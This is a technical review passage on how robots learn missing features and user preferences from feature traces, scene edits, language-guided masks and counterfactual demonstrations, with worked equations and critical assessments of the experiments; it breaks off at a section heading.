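A robot that recognises a gap in its features can ask for help. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021) introduced an input called a feature trace for this purpose. To teach the robot about a laptop, the person places the gripper above it, where the missing feature is strongest, and moves the gripper away until she is comfortable with the distance. She repeats this a few times in different directions. Unlike a demonstration, a trace doesn't show how to do the task, and it can pass through states that a good demonstration would avoid.

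A neural network φ learns to give each state a feature value that falls along every trace. For an earlier state s and a later state s′ on the same trace, the model is

P(s ranks above s′) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′)))

and training minimises the sum of −log P over all such pairs. If φ is 0.8 at the earlier state and 0.3 at the later one, the loss for that pair is 0.47. With the values reversed, it is 0.97. Because the pairs only fix an order within each trace, the method, known as FERL, also trains the network to give all the starting points similar values, and likewise all the end points. A trace of 39 states, the average in their robot experiments, yields 741 ordered pairs, so ten traces provide several thousand training examples.

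The robot then adds the new feature to its list with a weight of zero. It returns to the push it could not explain and applies the earlier update rule, but only to the new feature's weight.

Bobu and colleagues first tested FERL with traces that an expert had recorded on a physical arm. They compared it with maximum-entropy IRL, which trained a neural network to learn the reward from demonstrations. In each of three tasks, the robot knew two features and lacked one. One of the known features, the cup's angle, had a true weight of zero, to test whether the methods could ignore it. FERL's reward was closer to the true one in all three tasks, regardless of the amount of data. However, the methods differed in teaching as well as algorithm, because FERL received traces that isolated the missing feature, while IRL had to infer it from complete demonstrations. FERL's final update also does not change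 the weight of the cup's angle, which makes the angle easier to ignore.

Twelve people new to the method then taught three features by dragging a simulated arm with a cursor, because the pandemic ruled out work with the physical one. Their features had much smaller errors than untrained networks and were not significantly worse than the expert's (p = 0.096), although a study this small could easily miss a real difference. Rewards built from these features were also more accurate than the IRL rewards, even though the IRL method used expert demonstrations. But all the participants had technical backgrounds, the researchers told them which features to teach, and experts supplied the pushes used to set the weights. The study shows that people can teach a feature someone has described to them, which is easier than working out which feature is missing when a robot behaves badly.

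Even a trace that isolates one feature does not show which of the network's inputs matter. The full description of the arm and the objects contained 97 numbers, many of them redundant, and networks trained on it often picked up spurious correlations. Bobu and colleagues cut the inputs to 36, covering positions and the gripper's orientation. The networks still had trouble with some features, including distance from a laptop that was in a new place during the test. For their main results, they therefore trained each network on positions alone or on orientation alone. A program that chose between the two was right about 85% of the time. As an alternative, they suggest asking the person which kind of input is relevant.

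### Moving the objects instead of the robot

If the trouble with a push is that it changes many features at once, the person could leave the robot's motion as it is and change the scene. This is the idea behind FERRET, the method of Ngui and colleagues, in which the robot replays its motion while the person rearranges the scene. (A program can edit scenes as well, to explain why a policy failed, but here the edit comes from the person.)

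In the earlier example, she would slide the laptop away from the robot's path. The distance from the laptop would rise by 0.4 as before, but height and path length would not change. Even the rule that updates every weight would then give weights of 0.4, 0 and −1.

The benefit is greater when several objects stand close together. Suppose the gripper passes 5 centimetres from a laptop and 10 centimetres from a cup. Dragging the arm 30 centimetres directly away from both increases both distances by 30 centimetres, so either object could be the reason for the correction. Moving the laptop 30 centimetres instead changes the gripper's distance to the laptop but not to the cup, which separates the two explanations, as swapping the mugs did. The move also changes the laptop's distance from the cup and from the edge of the table, so the edit shows that the laptop matters but not which of its spatial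 relations does.

FERRET learns from either kind of trace, using the same ordering loss as FERL. In a scene trace, the object starts where the feature is strongest and ends where the feature is weak. Ngui and colleagues compare two designs for the network that learns from these traces.

The relational model describes each object separately. Its inputs are the gripper's position relative to the object, the distances to the object's centre and outline, the object's type, its attributes, and the attributes of anything the robot is carrying. One small network g turns each description r into a score, and the model combines the scores of all the objects:

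φ = softplus(τ log Σ exp(g(r)/τ))

With τ = 0.5, the value they used, the expression inside the brackets is close to the highest score. If the laptop scores 2 and the cup scores 0, it comes to 2.01, so the cup has almost no influence. The softplus function keeps the result positive, and a final step scales it to between 0 and 1. Because every position is relative to the gripper, moving an object 10 centimetres to the left produces the same description of that object as moving the gripper 10 centimetres to the right. The model can therefore learn the same feature from both kinds of trace.

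The graph model has fewer hand-built inputs. It represents the scene as a network of points, with one for the gripper and nine for each object (its centre and eight corners). Connections between points carry their relative positions and distances. The model passes information along these connections and reads the feature from the gripper's point. Because objects also connect to each other, the graph model can in principle represent an open cup standing next to a laptop, unlike the relational model, which only relates the gripper to one object at a time.

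The two versions are called Graph and SoftGraph. Graph scales all relative positions by the same fixed amount and passes information twice, so objects can affect each other before the result reaches the gripper. SoftGraph passes information once and divides each relative position by a constant plus the distance. If the constant were one metre, an object 10 centimetres away would produce an input of about 0.09, and an object 3 metres away would produce an input of 0.75. No input can exceed 1, which makes it harder for a large or distant object such as the table to dominate.

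Ngui and colleagues tested these models and FERL in three scenarios:

| Scenario | Kind of trace | FERL | Relational model | Graph and SoftGraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a laptop | Robot | Learned it | Learned it | Learned it, though Graph needed more data |
| Avoid a laptop | Scene | Failed, apart from small areas over the laptop | Learned it | Avoided far too wide an area |
| Avoid a laptop, with an irrelevant cup beside it | Robot | Failed | Failed | Failed |
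| Avoid a laptop, with an irrelevant cup beside it | Scene | Failed | Learned it | Avoided too wide an area |
| Avoid a laptop only when carrying an open cup | Robot | Treated open and closed cups alike | Distinguished them less well | Almost no error for the closed cup |

The scenario with the irrelevant cup most directly tests whether scene edits resolve ambiguity. With robot traces, no model learned that only the laptop mattered, and all of them gave high values to the area where the laptop and cup originally stood. With traces in which the laptop moved away, the relational model learned a feature close to the correct one. FERL failed with the same traces, so the edits helped only a model whose inputs could represent them.

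The graph models seem to struggle because they are flexible. Ngui and colleagues point out that these models can mix any object's geometry into the feature, which makes them less robust. The relational model can't do this because its designers, not the person, decided that only relations between the gripper and single objects would count. Its success therefore depends partly on that decision.

In the scenario with the open cup, all the traces came from moving the robot rather than editing the scene. To show that the laptop didn't matter when the cup was closed, Ngui and colleagues added "no preference" traces, along which the feature should stay constant. These traces directly mark a concept as irrelevant in a given situation, which an ordinary trace cannot do. None of the scenarios tested a preference about two objects both on the table, such as keeping a cup away from a laptop, although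 Ngui and colleagues give such preferences as a reason for editing scenes.

The evidence for FERRET is preliminary. Ngui and colleagues generated all the traces themselves, so they always moved the object that mattered. They trained each model with five random seeds for each number of traces and did not run a user study. A real owner in a hurry might clear away the laptop and the cup together, and the robot again could not tell which one had bothered her. Ngui and colleagues leave for future work how people would choose between moving the robot and moving the scene. They also leave the size of a preference for future work, because FERRET learns what to avoid but not how long a detour is worth taking to avoid it.

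They also entered attributes such as "open" or "full" by hand. In their extended-reality system, where people handle a virtual robot and virtual objects, a user can replace an empty cup with a full one to show that the contents matter. An owner could in principle replace a glass mug with a ceramic one in the same way. But if the list of attributes did not include material, the model would represent the two mugs identically and could not learn the difference from any edit.

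## Language as a guide to relevance: tests with simulated users and recorded demonstrations

A person can quickly tell a robot that a laptop matters by saying "stay away from the laptop". The sentence names the object, which a push or a demonstration cannot do. It doesn't specify how far away to stay or which way to go around the laptop, but a demonstration shows both. Several methods therefore combine the two, learning what matters from the sentence and how to act from the demonstration.

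Sentences also leave things out, and these methods fill the gaps with a language model's general knowledge. If a user demonstrates fetching an orange and says "bring me a fruit", the model can infer that an apple would also do. This works only if the model's common sense matches what that particular user wants. Most of the tests used simulated users or demonstrations recorded by the researchers, so the right answer was known but seldom came from a real user.

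### Hiding the irrelevant parts of an image

Andi Peng and various colleagues published three such methods in 2024. *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions* (Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) describes the first, language-guided abstraction (LGA), which selects what the robot sees. A vision system turns the camera image into a list of objects and their properties. Given the user's sentence, GPT-4 then labels each object type and colour as relevant or irrelevant to the task. Finally, a program produces a new image in which the pixels of relevant objects are 1 and all other pixels are 0.

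The robot learns by behaviour cloning from these masked images and never receives the sentence. When the sentence is "bring me a fruit", the mask shows both an orange and an apple as white shapes on black and hides a brush lying beside them, so a policy that has learned to fetch one fruit can fetch the other.

Peng and colleagues tested LGA in a simulator with 29 kinds of object and 81 colours and textures. In one test, they trained policies on 50 demonstrations with, for example, red and blue objects, then tested them on pink ones or with an added distractor. LGA performed better than behaviour cloning from the raw image and the sentence, and needed fewer demonstrations. In a study with 18 participants, people spent significantly less time correcting GPT-4's list of relevant features than writing the list themselves.

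The simulator supplied perfect outlines and names for the objects. A physical robot had to rely on ordinary vision models, and most of its failures came from objects that the captioning model could not describe well. Three of the researchers decided which objects truly counted as, say, "something to drink water out of", so the simulated results show that GPT-4's common-sense judgments were close to theirs.

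LGA would produce the same mask for both owners of the glass mug, because both say "get my mug". *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (Peng, Bobu and colleagues, 2024) uses the demonstrations to detect what the instruction omits. The program looks for two demonstrations that differ clearly even though LGA reduces their starting scenes to the same masked image. In the paper's example, the task is to throw away a can, and the demonstrated route crosses a shirt on the floor but goes around an electric drill. LGA hides both objects because neither has anything to do with the can.

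The program then prompts GPT-4 to list preferences that might explain why the behaviour changed between the two scenes, with a probability for each. If the most likely is "avoid electronics", the next mask keeps the drill. After learning this way, a physical robot also went around a laptop, which had not appeared in any demonstration. For the owner who considers the glass object a cup, the equivalent evidence would be one demonstration of fetching a ceramic mug and another of leaving the glass object on the shelf.

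When GPT-4's probabilities are too evenly spread, the robot asks the user instead of guessing. It measures the spread by the entropy

H = −Σ p log p

and asks if H is 1.0 or more. With natural logarithms, probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 give 0.39, so the robot goes ahead. Three equally likely explanations give 1.10, so it asks. Two equally likely explanations give only 0.69, and the robot would pick one of them. If the logarithms are to base 2, two equal explanations give exactly 1 and the robot asks, so the choice of base matters in just the situation that the two owners create.

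The version without user queries did better on average than LGA and behaviour cloning across nine simulated tasks with widely shared preferences, such as avoiding a hot stove, but the improvement was statistically significant in only four. Each policy had five test scenes, so the tests could easily have missed a real difference in the other tasks.

### Comparing a demonstration with the robot's own plan

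LGA and its successor change a policy's input, whereas the third method, ALGAE, builds an explicit reward. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) present it in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*. The method starts with an incomplete list of features, and the robot plans its best trajectory for the reward it has so far. If that reward covers only reaching the goal, the robot plans a straight line over the laptop, while the person's demonstration goes around it.

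GPT-4o receives the planned and demonstrated trajectories as lists of numbers, along with the object positions, and names the one feature that best explains the difference between the trajectories. It then writes code to compute that feature, such as the horizontal distance to the laptop. Maximum-entropy IRL fits the weights, the robot plans again, and the cycle repeats until the plan is close enough to the demonstration. Adding one feature at a time is meant to keep irrelevant ones out.

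In one test, a simulated arm carried a coffee cup past a laptop and a person. The comparison methods either got every feature from the language model at once, got the feature weights from it as well, or learned a reward directly from all 97 numbers that describe the scene. The table gives the true reward of the trajectory each method chose after the relevant object had moved, scaled from 0 (worst trajectory) to 1 (best).

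| What the simulated user cared about | ALGAE | Model lists all features | Model also sets weights | All 97 numbers | Random trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the laptop | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Height above the table | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Angle of the cup | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Distance from the person | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.38 |

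The reward learned from all 97 numbers was hardly better than picking a trajectory at random, as one would expect if it had fitted coincidences in the demonstrations. ALGAE's advantage was large for the laptop but absent for the person. When the goal moved instead, the model that proposed both features and weights scored 0.67 for the person and ALGAE scored 0.66. Peng and colleagues' figures don't support their claim that ALGAE did better on every feature.

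ALGAE also had help that a household robot would lack. It decided when to stop by comparing trajectories on the true features, but in practice the user would have to make that judgement. The prompt for the arm listed only two objects, the person and the laptop, which left few possible wrong answers. The prompt for a walking robot included a request for a feature that was "semantically sensible for the goal", which steers the model away from odd preferences, even those a user really has.

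### Masked IRL and the masking loss

All three methods discard whatever the language model leaves out, but *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, November 2025) lets the demonstrations counter those omissions. It trains one reward network for many users. The network takes a state s and an instruction ℓ and outputs a score r(s | ℓ).

For each demonstration and its instruction, GPT-4o produces a relevance mask m. For "stay away from the laptop", the mask should have ones for the positions of the gripper and the laptop and zeros for everything else. Training then adds random noise, drawn evenly between 0 and 1, to one irrelevant input at a time. If the reward changes, the network pays a penalty:

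masking loss = Σ (1 − mⱼ) |r(s⁽ʲ⁾ | ℓ) − r(s | ℓ)|

Here s⁽ʲ⁾ is the state with noise added to input j, and the sum runs over all inputs and all states in the demonstration. The factor 1 − mⱼ is 0 for relevant inputs, so the masking loss doesn't penalize the reward for responding to them. The full objective is the usual IRL loss, which measures how badly the reward explains the demonstrations, plus λ times the masking loss.

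The red mug that always stood on the right shows what this adds. The weights (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) for "red" and "right" explained the demonstrations equally well. Suppose the user now says "get the red mug", so that the mask is 1 for "red" and 0 for "right". If the noise added to "right" is 0.6, the reward changes by 0.6 × 0 = 0 under the first pair, 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 under the second and 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 under the third. The average noise is 0.5, which gives these losses per demonstration:

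| Weights (red, right) | IRL loss | Average masking loss | Total with λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0.13 | 0 | 0.13 |
| (1, 1) | 0.13 | 0.5 | 5.13 |
| (0, 2) | 0.13 | 1 | 10.13 |

The noise changes "right" without changing "red", much as swapping the mugs would, but nobody has to move them. For a weighted sum like this one, the masking loss amounts to penalizing the absolute values of only the irrelevant weights, so it can be used to select among the three pairs, while an ordinary penalty could not.

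### Why a penalty can survive a wrong mask

The simpler way to use a mask is to set every input marked irrelevant to zero. If GPT-4o wrongly marks colour as irrelevant, the network cannot recover it. For example, if the mugs swap sides at random and the user always takes the red one, a reward without colour can predict her choice only half the time, however many demonstrations she gives.

With the masking loss, the network may use colour if the better fit is worth the penalty. For a weight w on "red", which is never negative here, the objective per demonstration is

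ln(1 + exp(−w)) + λw/2

With λ = 0.2, the minimum is at w = ln 9, or about 2.2, and the reward predicts the red mug 90% of the time despite the wrong mask. With λ = 1 or more, the minimum is at w = 0, which is as bad as deletion. Hwang and colleagues used λ = 10 in simulation and 1 on the physical robot. Real trajectories have many more states and inputs than this example, so the thresholds would differ, but whether the reward tolerates a wrong mask clearly depends on λ.

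Another reason to prefer the penalty is that Masked IRL needs masks only during training. Afterwards, the network computes the reward from the state and the instruction alone. Deletion needs a mask whenever the robot uses the reward, so a mistake about a new instruction can immediately remove inputs the reward needs.

Both approaches beat the language-conditioned baseline, which used the same network and instructions but no masks, when the masks were perfect. With GPT-4o's masks, the penalty still beat the baseline, but deletion did poorly, particularly as the number of demonstrations grew.

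### Working out what "stay away" refers to

People often say only "stay away" without naming the object, so those two words aren't enough to determine the mask. Like ALGAE, Masked IRL uses a contrast, but it compares the demonstration with the shortest path between the same start and goal. GPT-5 receives both trajectories, the instruction and a description of the scene. Suppose the shortest path passes 10 centimetres from the laptop and 60 from the person, while the demonstration passes 40 centimetres from the laptop and 62 from the person. The model should then return "stay away from the laptop".

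If the demonstration stays away from two objects, the model can return an instruction for each, and both become training examples. This keeps the correct instruction in the data but may add a wrong one. For example, someone who swings wide of the laptop may also end up farther from the person by accident.

Hwang and colleagues tested six preferences for staying close to or away from the table, the laptop or the person. Some instructions left out the object ("stay close") and others left out the direction ("table"). The model made 1.12 suggestions on average, and these included the right one 76.4% of the time. A single random guess would be right a third of the time when the object was missing and half the time when the direction was missing, so the demonstrations evidently helped.

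The next comparison was between the masks that GPT-4o made from unclear, clarified and clear instructions. Precision is the share of inputs marked relevant that were in fact relevant, recall is the share of relevant inputs that the mask included, and F1 combines the two.

| Instruction | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| Clarified | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
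| Clear | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.88 |

Clarifying the instructions made the masks more selective but did not improve recall, although every measure rose according to the paper's caption. With clear instructions, the masks never omitted anything relevant, but some included irrelevant inputs. This seems at odds with the paper's suggestion that deletion failed because it removed relevant inputs. However, each instruction in this test concerned a single object, so such omissions may have occurred with longer instructions that combined several preferences.

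Reward learning improved as well. On new preferences, Masked IRL with clarified instructions had an average win rate 21.4% higher than the baseline with ambiguous instructions. The win rate is the share of trajectory pairs that a reward ranks correctly. But the clarified instructions came from the most accurate of five rounds of queries. Picking that round requires knowing the right answers, so the result somewhat overstates the method's performance.

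### The handover task

In the main experiments, a robot arm handed over a coffee mug in a scene with a table, a laptop and a person. The state consisted of 19 numbers: three for the gripper's position, nine for its rotation, three each for the positions of the person and the laptop, and one for the table's height. The simulated users cared about up to five features, such as the mug's angle or its distance from the person's face. A user could seek, avoid or ignore each feature, which gives 3⁵ = 243 combinations, or 242 without the user who ignores all five.

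The network trained on 40 of these preferences and then adapted to 30 others. Masked IRL performed well with as few as five demonstrations per preference. To match it, the language-conditioned baseline needed up to 4.7 times as much data, and deletion needed up to 33% more.

For the test on a physical arm, two experts guided the arm by hand to record 1,200 demonstrations, two for each combination of 50 preferences and 12 object arrangements. Hwang and colleagues measured regret, which is how much true reward the robot loses by choosing the trajectory with the highest learned reward. Masked IRL's regret was 44.8% lower than the baseline's when it used GPT-4o's masks and 59.4% lower when it used perfect ones, so errors in the masks removed about a quarter of the possible improvement. Its rewards also varied less when irrelevant inputs changed, but the training penalised nearly the same variation.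 The experts acted out preferences from a list, and nobody judged whether the robot then did what they wanted.

The state lists where each object is, so every entry in the mask already has a meaning. A camera image has no entry for "laptop position", and marking a pixel as irrelevant would be pointless if the laptop could appear there in the next frame. The state's 19 numbers also don't include colour or material. Masked IRL therefore does not show that relevance masks work on raw images, or that they could answer the question about the glass mug.

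Minjune Hwang and colleagues, whose simulated arm handled the larger of two cubes, did use images and a different mechanism. They turn each trajectory into a vector φ and the user's reason, such as "the cube is larger", into a vector ψ. The part of φ that lies along ψ is

φ∥ = (φ · ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ

Training fits the reward from this part to the user's preference between two trajectories. In the stricter version, it also pushes the rest of φ to contribute the same reward to both. The algebra does not stop the network from encoding colour along ψ, so the method's high accuracy after the colours were swapped is probably due largely to training on several tasks with conflicting colours.

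### Carrying an intent over to new objects

Even a correct reward may give arbitrary scores to objects that it has never met. Amin, Dennler and Bobu (2026), in *GIFT*, leave the reward alone and translate the new scene into familiar terms. Suppose a user has shown the robot how to pack a paintbrush. A language model, here GPT-4o, compares her demonstrations with trajectories she did not prefer and sums up the difference as an intent, such as "pack art supplies". When moulding clay turns up, the model judges that it serves the same intent and maps it to the paintbrush. Objects that don't serve the intent become distractors. If f is this mapping and ξ′ the new trajectory, the robot uses

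new reward(ξ′) = R(f(ξ′))

where R is the reward it learned originally. The gripper's position and other continuous quantities stay as they are.

The intent determines which objects count as similar. Clay is similar to a paintbrush when the intent is "pack art supplies", but not when it is "set aside painting supplies". Comparing objects by appearance matched the paintbrush with a broomstick, and comparing them by wording matched it with a toothbrush. Across four simulated tasks and more than 50 unseen objects, GIFT's win rate was 20% above that of the next best method in the two harder tasks and 7% above it in the other two.

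When Amin and colleagues gave the language model the same mapping job without the intent inferred from the demonstrations, it missed many of the relevant objects. This suggests that common sense is not enough, because it covers both art supplies and metal tools, and a demonstration has to show which grouping the user has in mind.

GIFT can still generalise too far. If an owner demonstrates fetching a ceramic mug, the inferred intent might be "bring something to drink from", and the robot would map the glass mug to the ceramic one, which would suit the first owner but not the second. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that the model infers intents at unpredictable levels of abstraction, and that GIFT cannot abstain when uncertain. GIFT also received written descriptions of the objects, so the tests did not include object-recognition errors.

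### Whose common sense?

The language model's common sense about what people want becomes important when an instruction leaves something out, as "get my mug" does. When an instruction is complete, the model only has to connect words to inputs. Some of Masked IRL's simulated users had strange wishes, such as keeping coffee close to a laptop, and a clear instruction conveys those as easily as sensible ones.

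The chosen test cases usually made that view look reliable. In one GIFT task, the robot had to store valuables, which included a diamond ring but not a paper ring. Most people would accept that distinction, but a parent whose child made the paper ring would not. If the robot stored the paper ring for that parent, the benchmark would count it as an error.

People disagree even about statements that someone considered obvious. In *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025) asked 2,046 people to judge 4,407 statements, with about 23 people rating each one. Nearly half rejected "Eighty percent of success is showing up". The researchers also scored 35 language models on how often they agreed with the majority and how well they predicted the majority's view. Twenty-five models scored below the median person, and the best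 scored above 64.5% of the participants.

Newer models may do better, and none of the statements concerned a user's instructions to a robot. But a higher score would not solve the problem, because the score measures agreement with the majority. If four owners in five did not care what a mug was made of, a model that always predicted the majority's answer would score perfectly and still produce the wrong mask for one owner in five. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, similarly objects that developers tune these models by combining many people's preferences into one reward, which describes an "average user" who may resemble nobody.

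Peng and colleagues state that ALGAE works only where the language model's priors match the desired behaviour. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), whose method adds, generalises and masks features, reports the same limitation for personal or counterintuitive preferences.

The most direct test comes from the preference-conditioned version of LGA. Twelve participants stated preferences that general knowledge could not supply, such as a favourite food or a preferred dish. Robots that learned from those statements succeeded more often than robots that relied on GPT-4's best guess. They also did significantly better than robots that ignored preferences. The robots that ignored preferences were the strongest competitors, so guessing a preference was no better than ignoring it. The study was small, and Peng and colleagues measured success against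 features that the same participants had picked by hand as relevant, which may not capture everything they wanted.

GPT-4's probabilities were more evenly spread for these personal preferences than for common ones, so the entropy rule would often have prompted a question. The rule does not help when the model is confident and wrong. Suppose an owner leaves the glass mug on the shelf because she thinks of it as a cup, but the model assigns 95% probability to a worry about breakages. The robot will not ask her, and it may leave her glass bowls and vases on the shelf too.

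## How counterfactual demonstrations let a user judge visual concepts

An owner who leaves the glass mug on the shelf knows why, so the robot could ask her whether the material matters, but a kitchen has too many other properties to ask about them all. Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation (DFA), a 2023 method by Peng and colleagues, chooses what to ask based on the robot's failure. A program looks for the smallest change to the scene that would have made the policy act as the owner wanted. It then shows her a counterfactual demonstration of what the policy would do after that change, and she says whether the changed concept should matter.

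### From a failure to a question

The procedure starts when the robot attempts a task and the user reports a failure. She then gives one demonstration from the same starting scene. The program needs this demonstration as a target because the robot has no successful run of its own in that scene.

Next, the program edits the starting scene, runs the unchanged policy in each edited version, and compares the policy's actions with the user's. When the actions match, the program shows her the failed run, the successful run, and the concept that differs between them. If she says the concept shouldn't matter, the program copies her demonstration once for each value the concept can take, changing the images but keeping her actions. The policy trains on the demonstration and the copies, and the procedure repeats if the robot still fails.

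In symbols, a function Φ turns an image s into a list of concepts, where Φᵢⱼ(s) is concept j of object i, such as the material of the mug. An editor changes entries in the list, and a generative model turns the result back into an image. If s′ is the scene where the robot failed and s_cf is an edited version, the program chooses the edit to

minimise Σ 1[Φᵢⱼ(s′) ≠ Φᵢⱼ(s_cf)]

subject to |a_cf(t) − a_h(t)| < ε at every step t

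The sum counts the concepts that the edit changes. The user's action at step t is a_h(t), the policy's action in the edited scene is a_cf(t), and ε is the largest difference that still counts as a match.

This constraint is stricter than requiring the robot to succeed. Suppose the robot crashed into the coffee table on its way to the glass mug. Removing the table would prevent the crash, but the policy would still steer through the space where the table had stood, while the owner's demonstration went around it. The actions differ, so the program rejects the edit. A drawback is that a policy that copied the owner's path one step late would also fail the test at every sharp turn. Peng and colleagues mention that a distance between whole trajectories could replace the step-by-step comparison.

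### One crash and two owners

Suppose a glass mug stands on the near shelf and a ceramic mug on the far one. The editor can make either object glass, ceramic or metal, or remove it. The factory's policy fetches the nearest mug but crashes if that mug is glass. Both owners say "get my mug" and see the crash. The first owner then demonstrates taking the glass mug, and the second demonstrates taking the ceramic one.

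| Edit to the scene | What the policy does | Matches first owner | Matches second owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near vessel becomes ceramic | Fetches it | Yes | No |
| Near vessel becomes metal | Fetches it | Yes | No |
| Near vessel disappears | Fetches the far mug | No | Yes |
| Any change to the far mug | Crashes | No | No |

For the first owner, the program finds that changing the near mug's material is enough to turn the crash into a success. She watches the crash with the glass mug and the success with a ceramic one, and says that material should not matter. The program then copies her demonstration with the near mug in ceramic and in metal, and the policy learns to make the same movements in all three scenes.

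For the second owner, only removing the glass vessel produces a match, so the program asks her about an object the robot should have ignored. She should answer that its material matters, since being glass is the only reason the robot should ignore it. Peng and colleagues draw the same distinction in their test tasks, where the distractor's colour is irrelevant to "ignore the distractor" but relevant to "ignore the red distractor". After she answers, the program makes no copies and the policy trains only on her demonstration.

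If she replied more casually that the cup was irrelevant, the program would make copies with a ceramic or metal vessel on the near shelf, all paired with her trip to the far shelf. The robot would then learn to go past a usable ceramic mug. She might also never get a question about the glass. If the glass vessel were the only one in the kitchen, she would demonstrate keeping the arm still, and perhaps no edit would make the policy keep it still.

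Two users can also give the same demonstration but different answers. Someone who wants only this glass mug would also take it from the near shelf and would see the same ceramic clip as the first owner. But she would say that material matters, which the robot could not have learned from her demonstration alone.

DFA produces copies for training only when the user answers "irrelevant". An answer of "relevant" adds no training data, so teaching the policy to behave differently with glass and ceramic would take another demonstration, one that shows what the user wants in the ceramic scene.

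### The cost of searching and the value of an answer

Peng and colleagues tested DFA in three simulated settings. The largest is VIMA, where a robot arm puts one object on another. An object can have any of 29 shapes and 81 colours. The program can change the shape to 28 others or the colour to 80 others, which gives 108 single-concept edits. If both may change, there are 29 × 81 − 1 = 2,348 edited versions.

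A VIMA scene can contain four objects, including two distractors. Such a scene allows 432 single-concept edits, 79,376 edits of one or two concepts, and about 30 trillion edits if every shape and colour may change. The program has to run the policy after each edit. At one second per run, the single-concept edits would take about 7 minutes, the edits of up to two concepts about 22 hours, and the full set nearly a million years.

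Because the objective favours small edits, a program can try single changes first and stop when one works. Peng and colleagues also shortened the search by checking whether an object's presence affected the policy before trying its shapes and colours. If only one of four objects matters, this takes 4 removals and at most 108 further edits instead of 432. Their search relied on privileged information about the order of the objects, which a robot in a home might not have. They suggest learning from earlier tasks which concepts are likely to cause failures.

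The user does none of this work. If she approves an object's colour as irrelevant, her single demonstration yields 81 versions, and if she also approves its shape, it yields 2,349. In MIT's *A faster way to teach a robot*, Peng explains why this matters: "I don't want to have to demonstrate with 30,000 mugs."

Some copies improve the policy more than others. *It's Not Just More Demos* uses its test of paired images to select short pieces of demonstrations in which the edits change the policy's actions in large and varied ways. In that method, designers rather than users decide what is irrelevant. In a simulated task where one arm passes a cube to another, 20 selected pieces raised average success under altered visual conditions from 30% to 96%, while 20 random pieces raised it to 56%. In a stacking task, 30 selected pieces raised success from 32% to 76%, compared with 60% for random ones.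 These are averages over only three training runs, and random selection did as well or better once there were many more pieces. A similar selection could reduce the training DFA needs. The user would still decide which concepts the program may vary, and the program would then use the copies that change the policy's actions in the largest and most varied ways.

The two methods also differ in the other data they train the policy on. *It's Not Just More Demos* mixes the altered pieces with the original demonstrations, because giving the altered pieces too much weight tended to harm performance in ordinary scenes. DFA's published algorithm uses only the new demonstration and its copies, so a policy could lose skills that don't appear in them.

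### Where the idea came from

DFA adapts a method for explaining image classifiers. Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, asked which parts of a picture would have to change for a network to give a different answer. For a bird that the network labels a crested auklet, their program takes a second picture, of a red-faced cormorant, and copies pieces of it into the first until the label changes. The copied piece might be the beak, which tells a person where to look when distinguishing the species. The edited features are

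f(I\*) = (1 − a) ∘ f(I) + a ∘ P f(I′)

Here f(I) and f(I′) describe the two pictures cell by cell, P rearranges the cells of the second, and a is a list with a 1 for each cell to replace and a 0 for each cell to keep. The program searches for the list with the fewest 1s that changes the label. This is the minimum-edit counterfactual problem, and DFA's objective has the same form, with concepts in place of cells and the user's actions in place of the new label.

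Finding even one replacement can take a lot of computation. If each picture has 16 × 16 cells, there are 256 × 256 = 65,536 possible pairs. Goyal and colleagues therefore also tried gradient descent, which adjusts fractional values of a and P instead of testing every pair. On the bird pictures, it found the same edits as the exhaustive search about 80% of the time. Peng and colleagues suggest a similar method for DFA, but it would need gradients through the policy, which they currently treat as a black box.

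*Counterfactual States for Atari Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Neal and colleagues, 2019) describes a network that generates an image slightly different from the current video game image, but one in which the agent would choose another action. In one image from Seaquest, a submarine game, a new enemy on the left would have made the agent turn around and fire. Some images showed situations the game doesn't allow, such as two submarines, and small objects like a shot could vanish. In a study with 30 people, 15 said they understood the agent better after seeing such images, 8 said they understood it less well, and 7 reported no change, which is weak evidence of a benefit (p = 0.098).

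These images explain a single action, but a robot's crash may result from a long series of actions. DFA therefore compares whole runs. It also edits only named concepts, so that a user can answer questions about them. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, a 2022 review, found few existing methods for generating counterfactuals for agents, and Peng and colleagues believed their method was the first to use counterfactuals to collect feedback for a robot.

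Their interest in having people diagnose failures came from *Fast Adaptation via Human Diagnosis of Task Distribution Shift* (2022), which asked people whether an agent had misunderstood the goal or didn't know how to reach it. The agent showed participants a masked image of the parts of the scene it attended to, and they identified the type of failure significantly better with this image than from the agent's actions alone. DFA asks for a more specific diagnosis, which people also gave more accurately after seeing the counterfactual demonstration.

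### Concepts missing from the list

DFA can only test concepts that its designers have listed. Peng and colleagues assume they know which kinds of property can vary, such as colour, though not which values the robot will encounter. They don't assume the list is complete. If the robot failed because the mug was in an unusual place and position isn't on the list, no edit should produce a match. The user then gets no question, and the policy learns only from her demonstration.

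The problem is harder to notice when changing a listed concept also changes one missing from the list. Suppose sunlight reflecting off the glass confuses the policy. Replacing glass with ceramic also removes the reflection, so the program identifies the material as the cause. The first owner truthfully says that material doesn't matter, and the policy learns to handle mugs of every material in that afternoon's light, but it may still crash when the sun shines on her metal kettle.

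### Editing a real scene

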